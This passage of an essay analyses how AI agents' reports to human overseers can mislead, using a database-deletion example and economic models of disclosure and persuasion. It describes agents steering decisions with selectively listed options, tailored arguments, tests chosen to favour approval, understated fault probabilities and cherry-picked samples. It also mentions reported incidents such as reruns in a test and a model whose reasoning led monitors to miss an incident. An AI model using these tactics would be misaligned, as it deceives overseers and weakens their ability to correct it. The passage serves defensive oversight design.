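Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who can hide facts about a product but cannot misstate them. If the buyer can tell that the salesman is withholding something, the buyer assumes the worst, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

"A backup exists" is a claim of this kind, because the company can check it. If a report on a deletion doesn't mention a backup, the overseer should assume there isn't one. But this inference is weaker if the agent may not have looked. Suppose that 80% of databases have a backup, and that the agent checks 70% of the time and mentions a backup only if it finds one. When the report doesn't mention a backup, there is then a 45% chance that none exists. The overseer can remove the ambiguity by requiring the agent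 to report whether it checked and to include a record of the check.

People often fail to infer that withheld information is unfavourable. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in which one player could disclose information to another or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about information they hadn't been given, unless they got repeated feedback. A fixed form would probably help overseers, because an empty space after "Backup last restored on" is easier to notice than a missing sentence.

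The good report about the old database contains both kinds of claim. The overseer can check when the hosting contract ends, what another month costs and whether the 23 records really are mismatched. Nobody can check the 4% chance of a fault in advance, and it depends on the agent's initial guess of 10%. But an overseer who distrusts that guess can replace it. If the initial guess is 20%, the same 23 mismatches give a chance of about 8%, which is well above the 4.4% threshold, so the company should extend the hosting.

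When nobody can check a product's quality, Grossman proposes a warranty against something people can observe later, such as a car breaking down. A seller who refuses to offer a full warranty reveals doubts about the product. The new database's supplier could promise to pay for a rebuild if a fault appears within a month. An AI agent has no money to stake on its forecast, so the company needs another way to give it a reason to forecast accurately.

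### Steering the overseer with true statements

An agent can influence a decision through the options it lists. Suppose it favors ending the old hosting and writes, "We can extend for a year for $240,000 or let it end." Both choices exist, but so does a one-month extension for $20,000, and an overseer who doesn't know this will probably let the hosting end. Every report should include the cheapest way to keep the option open long enough to learn something useful.

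An agent that has worked with an overseer for months knows which arguments persuade them. If its plan would delete the second copy of some data, it could stress the risk of a leak from that copy to an overseer who worries about privacy. In *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019) studied firms and political campaigns that choose what to disclose based on what they know about each person. They found that this can benefit both the sender and the recipient. An option report that leaves out what its reader doesn't care about is quicker to read. But the agent can use the same knowledge to get a plan approved, and an overseer can't tell from one report whether it was tailored to save them time or to win their approval. They might be able to tell by comparing it with the report the agent would send to a colleague with different concerns.

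The agent can also choose which evidence to collect. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009) asked when one person can change another's action by choosing what information the other receives. Suppose the chance of a fault is 10%, so the overseer would keep the old database at an average cost of $25,000. The agent proposes a quick test that every sound database passes and that catches 59% of faulty ones. In 1,000 such moves, 900 sound databases and 41 faulty ones would pass. Only 4.4% of those that pass are faulty, which is just below the threshold, so even an overseer who understands the test perfectly will approve the deletion.

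The agent gets the decision it wants in 94% of cases without hiding anything. The company saves only about $400 on average compared with always keeping the database, while a test that caught every fault would have saved $18,000. The overseer should therefore ask which other tests the agent could have run, or choose the test before the agent knows which result would suit it.

### When the score becomes a target

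A company that receives thousands of option reports may start to rank its agents by the total value of the options they close. An agent can lower its total by preserving options, as the company intends, but also by guessing a smaller chance of a fault. If it puts the chance at 3% instead of 4%, the reported loss falls from $18,000 to $13,500. An even easier way is not to look for lost options. If the company instead rewards agents for finding many losses, they have a reason to pad their reports with trivial ones.

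Repeating a measurement can also make a score misleading, as the reruns in Epoch AI's test did. In the earlier calculation, five days of comparing records gave a 22% chance of missing a faulty database. Suppose the agent draws five samples of records over those days and reports only the one with the fewest mismatches. If the samples are independent and each has a 22% chance of missing the fault, the chance that the reported sample misses it is 71%. Overseers would need a record of all five samples to see the problem, because the reported figure would be a real measurement.

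Companies can reduce the pressure by using scores to decide which reports to read first, rather than to reward the agents. This may not be enough, because a model that has learned to please graders tailors its behaviour to what it believes someone is grading. Højmark and colleagues also warn that penalising such a model for bad behaviour may only teach it what graders reward in that setting. If a company uses the misleading reports it catches to train an agent, later audits of the same kind may find fewer of them even though the agent misreports as often elsewhere. The company should keep some checks out of training so that it can detect this.

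### What outside checks can verify

| Check | What it can verify | What it can't verify |
|---|---|---|
| Records kept outside the agent | What the agent did, which tests it ran, and when contracts end | Losses nobody recorded, and what will happen next |
| A second system that stress-tests the plan | Whether the evidence supports the agent's assumptions, and whether the plan fails in futures the agent left out | Facts hidden from both systems, and mistakes both make |
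| A rehearsed recovery | Whether the company can go back today, and at what cost | Whether it still can next month, and whether it will need to |
| Scores for past forecasts | Whether the agent's probabilities have been about right over many cases | Any single forecast, and failures of a new kind |

Somebody had to search the records to find the reruns in Epoch AI's test and the break-ins by Claude models. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that also involved internet access. In August, it found the fourth incident in that set, seven months after the incident happened. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Records are also no more trustworthy than the agent's own report if the agent can edit them.

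A second system needs access to the evidence, and may do better without the first agent's explanation of it. The copies of Mythos 5 that saw each result separately mostly recognised it as real. But when Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, the monitors concluded from Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated, so they would have missed the incident. For the old database, the second system should get the raw comparison of records and make its own estimate of the chance of a fault before it sees the agent's 4%. The two systems may still both overlook the possible merger if they run on the same model.

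Adding a second reporter can also make the first one less forthcoming. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosing checkable information is burdensome, each reporter may disclose less because another might do it. The recipient can then be worse off than with a single reporter. When concealing information is burdensome instead, an additional reporter encourages the others to reveal more. This is a reason to make disclosure easy, for example by filling in contract dates automatically, and to penalise omissions.

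Rehearsing a recovery lets the overseer check the agent's claim that the company can go back. It doesn't test the agent's forecast of a fault, so for that the overseer has to rely on the agent's record. One common method scores each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if a fault appears and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is 10%, an agent that says 10% scores 0.0900 on average and one that says 2% scores 0.0964, so honest forecasts score better over a long enough period.

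However, that period can be very long. Over 20 moves with a true fault rate of 10%, the agent that says 2% still has a 39% chance of getting the better score. Over 100 moves, its chance falls to about 6%. Probably only a supplier that handles many moves could collect a long enough record. The record may also stop being a good guide when the supplier replaces the model behind the agent. Someone other than the agent has to record the outcomes, because the agent could otherwise improve its score by failing to notice faults.

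Penalties for inaccurate forecasts would probably reduce exaggeration without ending it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models senders who are penalised for lying, for example because someone audits a random share of their reports. The senders almost always exaggerate, and receivers expect this and correct for it. An agent that estimated an 8% chance of a fault might report 5%, and the overseer would read 5% as 8%. An agent that estimated 5% and reported it honestly would then seem to be hiding a larger risk, so it too would have a reason to understate the risk. The most favourable claims remain the least informative, because senders in a range of good situations all make the same claim. As the penalties increase, reports come closer to the truth.
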